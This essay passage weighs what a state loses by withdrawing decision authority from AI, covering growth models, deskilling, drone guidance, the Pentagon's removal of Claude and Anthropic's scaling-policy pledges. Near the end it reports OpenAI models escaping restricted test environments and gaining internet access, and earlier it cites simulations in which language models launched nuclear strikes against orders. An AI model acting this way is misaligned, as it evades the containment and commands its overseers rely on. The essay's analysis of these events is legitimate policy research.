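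The estimate has two weak points. The 27 per cent saving comes from experiments published in 2023, with tools far less capable than today's. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years. That assumption now looks wrong. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who doubt that growth will be very fast, write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the explosion in capabilities is already happening.

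Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. They assume that AI can affect 60 per cent of work, that half of this is profitable to automate, and that the saving is 40 per cent. Multiplying these figures together, and then by labour's share of the value produced, which they put at 57 per cent, gives a productivity gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years. That is roughly ten times Acemoglu's result, although none of the three assumptions is more than about three times his. B would then be about 7 per cent ahead of A, a loss A would certainly feel, but it is common for countries to have richer neighbours.

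### A lead that keeps growing

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that the leading country in AI might one day produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Davidson calls the post speculative, and it concerns a later stage of the technology, when AI and robots can do essentially all human work.

A country today can use its income to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. Once machines can do everything workers do, a country can turn output into more labour, which then produces more output. Its growth rate then rises as its economy gets larger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with an equation in which output after *t* years is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the strength of the feedback.

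Suppose A's economy starts at 1 and B's at 2, and that *k* is 0.02, so that A at first grows by 2 per cent a year and B by 4. After ten years, A is at 1.25 and B at 3.3. After twenty, A is at 1.7 and B at 10. B is now six times as large as A, although they have had the same technology throughout and differed only in their starting size.

This would make even a temporary withdrawal dangerous. Under ordinary growth, a country that gave up AI for five years and then resumed using it would stay behind by a fixed proportion, but in Davidson's equation the gap would keep widening even after the country resumed. A's parliament might then be afraid to try withdrawal for a trial period of a few years.

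One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so what matters is the size of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 per cent. But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps performed in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third.

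Davidson finds another objection more convincing, which is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would resist that effort, since they would earn more by selling abroad. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human will know anything worth leaking.

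Copying would help a country that had withdrawn authority from AI, but perhaps less than it would help others. Davidson expects technology to spread partly because American AI systems will tell workers in places like Germany how to use existing factories to build robots. A country that wanted its own managers back in charge would have to refuse those instructions. It could still buy the robots, or medicines that AI had designed, so it would benefit from B's progress even if its own output grew more slowly.

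The post gives no growth rate for the coming decade. The 30 per cent figure comes from Davidson's earlier *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which examined whether the world economy would grow that fast at any time before 2100. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory by adding a second feedback, in which better technology in one field speeds up research in others. Growth explodes if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produced a singularity, or infinitely fast growth, within six years.

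No real economy will do that, which suggests that the model leaves out whatever would eventually slow growth. Phil Trammell offers one possible reason for a slowdown in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two factories produce twice as many cars as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. A country with a million AI researchers would therefore advance less than a thousand times as fast as one with a thousand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but that progress will be slower in fields that need expensive experiments, such as drug development.

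### Between the extremes

Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, reached much lower figures with another group a few months later. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, AI raises GDP in 2030 above what it would otherwise have been by 1.6 per cent in a modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in a substantial one and 32 per cent in an extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

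The two papers differ mostly on how much AI speeds up research. Korinek and colleagues assume that research still depends on physical work that AI cannot do, so in their model faster discovery adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. They acknowledge that the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and therefore cannot produce an explosion. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and stops in 2030, which is too early for a state planning to withdraw AI from its tax office permanently.

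The extreme scenario also shows how B might suffer by not withdrawing. Nearly one in five of its workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed in 2030, and labour's share of national income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. A would be poorer than B but might have lower unemployment, which could matter more to its voters than its GDP ranking.

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and find 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. They mention several insiders who expect much more, including Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent. If B grew at 4 to 5 per cent a year while A stayed at 2 per cent, B's economy would be between 21 and 34 per cent larger than A's after a decade.

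Official statistics cannot yet settle how much AI raises productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that two economists disagreed about its effect in the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson noted that the economy had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 while output kept growing at a healthy pace, and he took this as evidence that AI was raising productivity. Torsten Slok found no effect of AI in the data and left open whether one would appear later. Alex Imas, who had earlier seen no effect in the national figures, wrote in a March update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they had begun to show one. But many things can raise output per worker for a year. Korinek and colleagues point out that figures showing little effect today are consistent with either a modest effect or the start of an extreme one, since almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

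On most of these estimates, a state that withdrew alone would lose between 1 per cent and a third of its income relative to its rival over ten years. A loss at the upper end would be painful and might well bring down the government, but it would not ruin the state as losing a war would. The estimates that do imply ruin assume that AI takes over research and physical production as well as office work. A state that believed them would have reason to fear withdrawing authority from AI in those fields much more than in taxation.

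### More code but few more programs

Software development has gone further than most industries in adopting AI, so it gives some idea of how much a firm gains by using it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

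Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised until a task is done, recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online software stores. New apps had become more common overall, but people did not use new apps more in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not yet found them.

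The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. But it suggests that a firm could fall far behind its rivals in the amount of code it writes and only slightly behind in what it sells. If lending works the same way, a bank that takes decisions back from AI may lose less business than one would expect from the software's speed.

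Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work that people still do. Someone has to review the code, approve it and decide when to release it, and extra code is worth little until then. The study estimates the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, which is very low.

A simple example shows what such a low figure implies. Let C be the amount of code and R the amount of reviewing, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3). If AI doubles the code and people review at their old pace, output rises by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if AI also takes over the reviewing and doubles both, output doubles.

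Approving code is a decision that others act on, so a firm that lets AI do it has delegated authority in the sense used here. This makes the finding less reassuring for A. As long as people make the final decisions in both countries, their pace limits both economies, and A loses little by keeping this requirement. If B lets AI make those decisions, the limit applies only to A. Estimates of what AI adds to growth may be low partly because people have kept so much authority. If so, they are a poor guide to the growth of a rival that has given it up.

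B would gain this advantage only if the software made good decisions. A firm that released twice as many programs without human review would gain little if customers returned half of them. Where AI reviews work as well as people do, A's parliament has less reason to want the decisions back, unless it objects to machines making them at all.

### Skills that people lose

The estimates so far set the loss from withdrawing equal to the gain from AI. That is reasonable if A withdraws in the first year or two, when its people still know how to do the work. If A withdraws later, it would lose the gain, and its people would also be worse at the work than they were before AI.

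Suppose A has 1,000 tax inspectors when it hands assessment to AI, and keeps them employed in case it changes its mind. If 5 per cent leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 600 remain after ten years. If those who stay become 3 per cent slower each year for lack of practice, they can do only 44 per cent of the work that the original 1,000 did. Suppose also that taxes bring in 40 per cent of GDP and that a tenth of this depends on assessments by inspectors. A would then lose revenue worth about 2.2 per cent of GDP in the first year after withdrawal, and more if the number of returns had grown. That is more than the total benefit Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years. The figures for A are invented, but they show how a country could gain very little from AI and still find it expensive to withdraw.

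In a paper from May 2026, summarised by the Chinese outlet 潮新闻 in *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026), Acemoglu considers doctors who rely on AI for diagnoses. Each patient gets an answer, but the doctors stop gaining experience of their own. If the same thing happens in enough professions, society can lose general knowledge and settle into a state that the paper calls knowledge collapse. In the model, making AI more accurate beyond a certain point also leaves society worse off, because people have even less reason to learn.

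The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a more extreme version in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which he presents as an unlikely worst case. He thinks human ability could fall, although forecasters usually treat it as fixed when they compare it with AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks people may invest less in learning, and he adds that they may have fewer skilled people to imitate. Firms might then replace workers with AI even at tasks where people once had the advantage.

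Both works are mainly theoretical, but there are some early signs from programming. According to Scientific American, junior developers who rely too heavily on AI may find it harder to write code on their own and to understand the code AI has written. Developers who learned their trade before these tools existed are presumably in less danger, but they will retire. A tax office may go through the same change. For the first few years its inspectors would be experienced but out of practice, and later most would never have assessed a return without AI.

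Withdrawing authority from AI is cheapest soon after it has taken over, while the old staff are still there, but parliament will have had little time to discover what is wrong with the system. By the time citizens have received unexplained tax demands for years, the people who could have replaced the system have left. Paying to maintain fallback capacity would slow this loss.

AI might also help people recover skills they have lost. Judy Hanwen Shen, a researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that people should aim to use AI to deepen mental effort instead of avoiding it. A tax office that had taken decisions back could use its old software to explain past cases to new inspectors and check their first assessments. If that cut their training from three years to one, it would shorten the period in which A was most exposed to competition from B.

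## What withdrawing alone costs a military

A state whose income falls behind a rival's can still feed its people and change its policy at the next election, but one whose army falls behind may lose a war in weeks, with no chance to change its policy. War also differs from trade because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. A state can sell more to a rival that becomes richer, but it is less safe when the rival's missiles become more accurate, even if its own forces are as good as they were the year before.

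Small differences can also matter more in war than in economic competition. Lanchester's square law is a simple model of battle in which each side destroys enemy units at a rate that depends on how many units it has left and how well they shoot. As the losing side shrinks, it can shoot back less, so its disadvantage grows. Suppose A and B each start with 1,000 tanks and B's shoot 10 per cent better. If they fight to the end, A loses all 1,000 and B still has about 300. A country whose economy was 10 per cent less productive than its rival's would not suffer a comparable loss.

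Real armies dig in, retreat and get help from allies, and Ukraine has held out for years against a larger enemy. The model therefore describes what governments fear better than what usually happens. Still, a government may not learn how its army compares with B's until the war has started, whereas a company sees its sales every quarter. The government has reason to plan for the worst case, so handing a decision back to people looks risky even if the true loss would be small.

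### The argument from speed

The main military argument for giving AI authority is that people are too slow. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, present this argument to warn about where it leads. They expect commanders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper software to conclude that the software should take over, and they add that refusing to use it may come to look irresponsible.

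Missile defence is the clearest case. Suppose A's radar picks up 20 missiles 40 seconds before they hit, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target, which leaves 25 seconds to decide. Software can fire at all 20 almost at once, while an officer who takes five seconds over each can approve only five shots, so 15 missiles get through. A could put four officers on duty to approve all 20 shots, but B could then launch 40 missiles. Five seconds is also too short to judge much beyond what the software displays, so the officers would mostly be approving its advice.

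An officer could instead decide in advance, for example by letting the software fire for the next hour at anything that flies like a missile towards the port. The officer would still decide when to use the software, but not which shots it fires.

The 25 seconds depend on the speed of B's missiles and the range of A's radar, so A's officers would have no more time if B put officers back in charge of its own interceptors in place of AI. Air defence is therefore a poor candidate for joint withdrawal. Each state would reduce the risk of accidents but give up protection against missiles from the other and from any third country.

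Joint withdrawal makes more sense where AI helps an army attack. Suppose B's software can find one of A's guns and send a drone to hit it within five minutes, while A's human staff need an hour to do the same to B. A's gun crews must keep moving to survive, while B's can stay in place and fire. If both armies went back to human staff, both would need an hour, so neither would have an advantage in speed.

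Other military decisions leave time to think. A government considering whether to start a war usually has days or months and chooses the moment itself, so it would gain nothing by deciding in one second. Even nuclear retaliation need not be immediate, though a missile can cross the world in about half an hour. Fujimoto and Benz recount that nuclear states came to rely on a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate even after the enemy has struck first. A state with missile submarines at sea can wait until it knows what has happened. Only a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first strike has a strong reason to hurry.

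Software can affect a decision that formally belongs to a person. JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its sensors and commanders, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. It also aims to include nuclear command and communications. A president could keep the sole right to order a launch and still depend on AI to know whether an attack was under way.

### Drones that finish the flight alone

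The best evidence on what AI adds in combat comes from small drones in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers.

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers it by radio while watching a video feed. The signal can arrive two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres. Russian units also carry jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they are protecting, so pilots often lose control just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot flies to the area, picks out a target on the screen and flips a switch. Software on the drone then follows the target and steers the rest of the way. The drone can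 lock on from outside the jammed area, so losing the signal no longer matters much.

According to Bondar, this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without guidance and between one and two with it. One company's guidance module costs only 50 to 100 dollars. An army that gave up guidance would have to build several times as many drones to do the same damage, or accept doing less.

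These figures come from interviews, and no one appears to have tested the two kinds of drone against similar targets in similar conditions. Several people from different military units and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies make drones or guidance systems. They also don't quite fit Bondar's own summary that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, since the midpoints of the ranges imply five times. A hit means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

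The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, and the software is only about twice as good as they are. But soldiers can learn to use guided drones in a day or less, so an army that relies on these drones may stop training people to fly without guidance and, like A's tax office, lose the skills it would need to withdraw.

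Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying just 10,000 with AI guidance, or about one in 200. A country could therefore fight a large war that year with people steering almost all of its drones, at least against an enemy in much the same position. That may not last. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to field AI drones, and whichever country gave up AI guidance now would probably be doing so alone.

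Even so, the hit rates are weaker evidence about authority than they appear. In the systems Bondar describes, a person chooses the target and the software steers the drone. The pilot gives up the chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres of jamming, and if a civilian walks into view during that time, the pilot can't call off the attack. This is a real loss of control, but much smaller than if the drone decided whom to attack.

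Some Ukrainian companies want to build drones that choose their own targets. One plans a drone that, given only a point on a map, would find its target, bomb it and fly home without radio contact. Bondar gives no hit rates for such a system, so A can't use her figures to estimate how much it would lose by having people choose the targets. A may also be able to avoid jamming in other ways. The pilot from the 110th Brigade expected more use of drones on fibre-optic cables, which no one can jam and keep the pilot in control until impact.

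### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026, during a war, the US government ordered its armed forces to remove Claude, a widely used AI model made by Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

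The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

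The armed forces meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran, as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relayed a Washington Post report that Maven was producing coordinates for missile strikes and ranking targets by importance. This did not breach the order, since the six months had only begun, but it suggests that commanders did not want to give up the software while they were fighting. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

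Engineers had to take Claude out of one system at a time, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. An expert quoted by Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change had taken about seven months and ended roughly a month late.

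The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so its legal power to stop using Claude was never in doubt.

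The case is weak evidence about returning decisions to people, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models. Maven's users moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and Michael said they liked ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. He had an incentive to describe the change as a success, but if he was even roughly right, the armed forces lost little by it. It took a large bureaucracy seven months to change suppliers during a war. Going back to human analysts would not have required security approval for new software, but it would have required enough trained analysts, and the case doesn't show whether the Pentagon still had them.

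It is also unclear how much authority Claude had. According to Scientific American, it summarised information for the Pentagon and could not fire a weapon. Officers may have examined the targets that Maven suggested, or approved long lists of them unread during a bombing campaign. The order did not address this. Its purpose was closer to the opposite of withdrawing authority from AI, since the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

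Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. In a memorandum the following month, the president told agencies to adopt models from several suppliers and to make sure that no outsider could disable a system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. These measures protect the armed forces against losing any one supplier but don't prepare them to work without AI, which the president also told agencies to adopt faster.

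An official's account in Vincent's article suggests that militaries will accept slower tools when they think the reason is good enough. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect AI to email. This is a single anecdote about office work, but the Pentagon was evidently willing to lose some speed on its own networks.

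### Errors and accidental wars

The argument from speed depends on the faster system making good decisions. A machine that fires at the wrong target within a second can do more damage to its owner than an officer who takes a minute. Suppose A's radar tracks 10,000 civilian flights a day, and the software mistakes one in a million for a missile. Without an officer to check, the system would fire at an airliner about once every 100 days. The officer's delay is well worth accepting in peacetime, when real attacks are rare, but it may not be once missiles are arriving in large numbers.

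A could therefore require an officer's approval on ordinary days and let the software fire on its own once an attack began. A surprise attack would still catch A in the slower mode, and someone would have to decide when to switch. But A would take back authority for most of the year without giving up its defence in a long war.

Errors matter most with nuclear weapons. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he distrusted the system and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system would leave room for this kind of disobedience. If the Soviet Union had retaliated, the United States would have fired real missiles back. A human check on nuclear launches protects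 the country that keeps it, whatever its rival does, so each state has good reason to keep one even without a treaty.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. Today's models are far more capable than the ones tested, and a simulated crisis differs greatly from a real one. The results are a reason to test any system before giving it command of weapons, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would start a war.

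A mistake is also harder to explain when a machine makes it. If A's software sinks one of B's ships, B will want to know whether A meant to do it and whether it will happen again. A may not know, because its engineers can't say why the system fired. B then has to decide how to respond while suspecting the accident was an attack.

For these reasons, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. They call this counterintuitive, since a country has no particular trust in an adversary's officers. But it may trust the adversary's software even less, and an accident on the adversary's side could drag it into a war that neither government wanted.

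The suggestion identifies a common interest, but it doesn't show that either state would keep its own officers in charge. That depends on whether the danger from a state's own software outweighs the speed it would lose. For nuclear launch, the danger is great enough that a state would keep its officers in charge despite the delay. When a guided drone misses and hits an empty field, the danger to its owner is small, so A could want B to give up such drones while keeping its own.

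B also has reason to doubt A's motives, because a slower enemy is easier to defeat. If A asks B to put officers back in charge of choosing targets, B may see this as an attempt to gain an advantage, especially if A still uses software to choose its targets.

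## Whether laws and pledges hold when rivals press ahead

A state can promise in advance to withdraw authority from AI even if it expects to lose a great deal by doing so. The view that national law and capacity come first relies on such promises. But the more a state stands to lose, the more tempted it is to change the rule once a rival presses ahead.

No country has yet had to keep a promise to withdraw authority from AI while a hostile neighbour kept its systems. The closest evidence comes from an AI company's pledge to pause development, a European law on high-risk AI, and constitutional clauses on debt in Germany and nuclear power in Austria.

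### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which described dangerous levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to stop training a model, and not to release it, if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The promise covered building and releasing new models rather than taking decisions back from systems in use. It still resembles a revocation clause, because the company made it before knowing how much it would lose by keeping it.

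Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were manageable. In May 2025 it introduced its third level of safeguards, which includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and that it had built better filters because of the policy. The next levels looked much harder to meet. The announcement quotes a RAND report's statement that protecting a model from theft by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

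The company dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, before its models had reached those levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It says the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

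Anthropic's argument is mainly that pausing would be futile. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Anthropic expected a pause to reduce its influence over how others build AI, but did not argue that it would go bankrupt. That is a loss relative to its rivals, though Anthropic's policy describes it as a loss for the world.

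Anthropic's case for continuing depends on its claim about influence, because the futility of stopping is a weak reason on its own. To show that stopping would make the world less safe, Anthropic has to show that its presence among the leading developers does more good than its models do harm. It may be right, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one.

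The announcement also cites politics and the difficulty of measuring risk. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so it was unlikely to impose the same safeguards on everyone. Tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high.

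When thresholds are unclear, those who apply them may also avoid declaring them crossed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A law in state A that required withdrawal whenever an agency found an AI system unsafe would give ministers the same reason to avoid such a finding. An expiry date avoids this problem because it takes effect whatever the agency finds.

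### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
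| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first commitment applies when Anthropic is in a position to wait. The second is conditional, like the commitments that states A and B might exchange.

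Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within two months of one another, and one of the rivals lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither condition for delay is met. The old promise would have mattered most in this situation, which may be common, since Amodei describes leading American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

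Uncertainty also favours carrying on, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors and, according to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. A treaty between A and B would also have to set a default for when information is poor. If each must withdraw authority from its AI systems unless it catches the other cheating, both must withdraw even when neither can verify what the other is doing. If each must withdraw only once it has proof that the other has done so, both can leave their AI systems in charge.

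In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. Anthropic called the addition mostly a clarification. The wording allows the company to pause without obliging it to.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

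Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its central safety promise. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them think the promise was binding. They add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic's pledge had been conditional from the start, though the condition was in a footnote. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though the company promised to press the US government for regulation in that case.

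Anthropic replies that the policy was always a "living document", and that it chose to admit the problem openly rather than define the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. According to Semafor, the company now prefers flexible responses to binding itself in advance.

Williams and Freund mostly accept this reply, though their first reaction was "rather negative". They think Anthropic did better to drop the promise and explain why than to keep it and pause, which would have left the company behind, or to keep it and later use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. But they fear that other companies will follow by weakening their own policies, and they point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

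Williams and Freund's defence is persuasive about honesty, but they concede that the pledge would probably have failed. They say they worried less than others about its removal partly because they had never expected the company to pause. A promise that informed outsiders expect to fail cannot reassure a rival. The pledge was also easy to remove, because no competitor, customer or government has to agree to changes to the policy. The chief executive and one other officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up.

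The case is therefore only a weak test of national law, because a company chose to bind itself under rules it could rewrite, and it rewrote them before the hardest part applied. A's parliament could make its own clause harder to change.

### Slowing down without a promise

Later in 2026 two companies each slowed its development work on its own, although no law required it. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out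 of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expected to have to pause again.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though he still rejects a complete halt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" for such a close race.

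None of this took authority away from AI systems already serving customers or governments. The closest case was OpenAI's decision to bar internet access when it resumed training, but this is a modest example at best because a model had obtained that access by mistake.

These acts are evidence against the claim that slowing down alone always means ruin, since both companies remained among the leaders. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its plans. In Lindblom's account of the market as a prison, investors would punish such a decision automatically, and that morning they did not. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially when the same essay also proposed new laws for the whole industry. A delay of a few weeks also does not show that a company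 could survive a delay of several years.

Anthropic may have been able to accept the six-week delay because its effect was small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its other research. Lifland thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

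Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's few days need not conflict, because they measure different things. A company whose next model is six weeks late may lose customers even if its research hardly slows. Such a delay would be a poor choice for anyone who only wants to gain time. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the number of days gained does not measure whether it succeeded.

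The same essay also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this restriction into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

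Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law that would bind every leading company. Acting alone, Anthropic accepts a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The company describes the shorter wait as an experiment and a first step, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a company will accept some restraint alone, but less than it would if its rivals were also bound.

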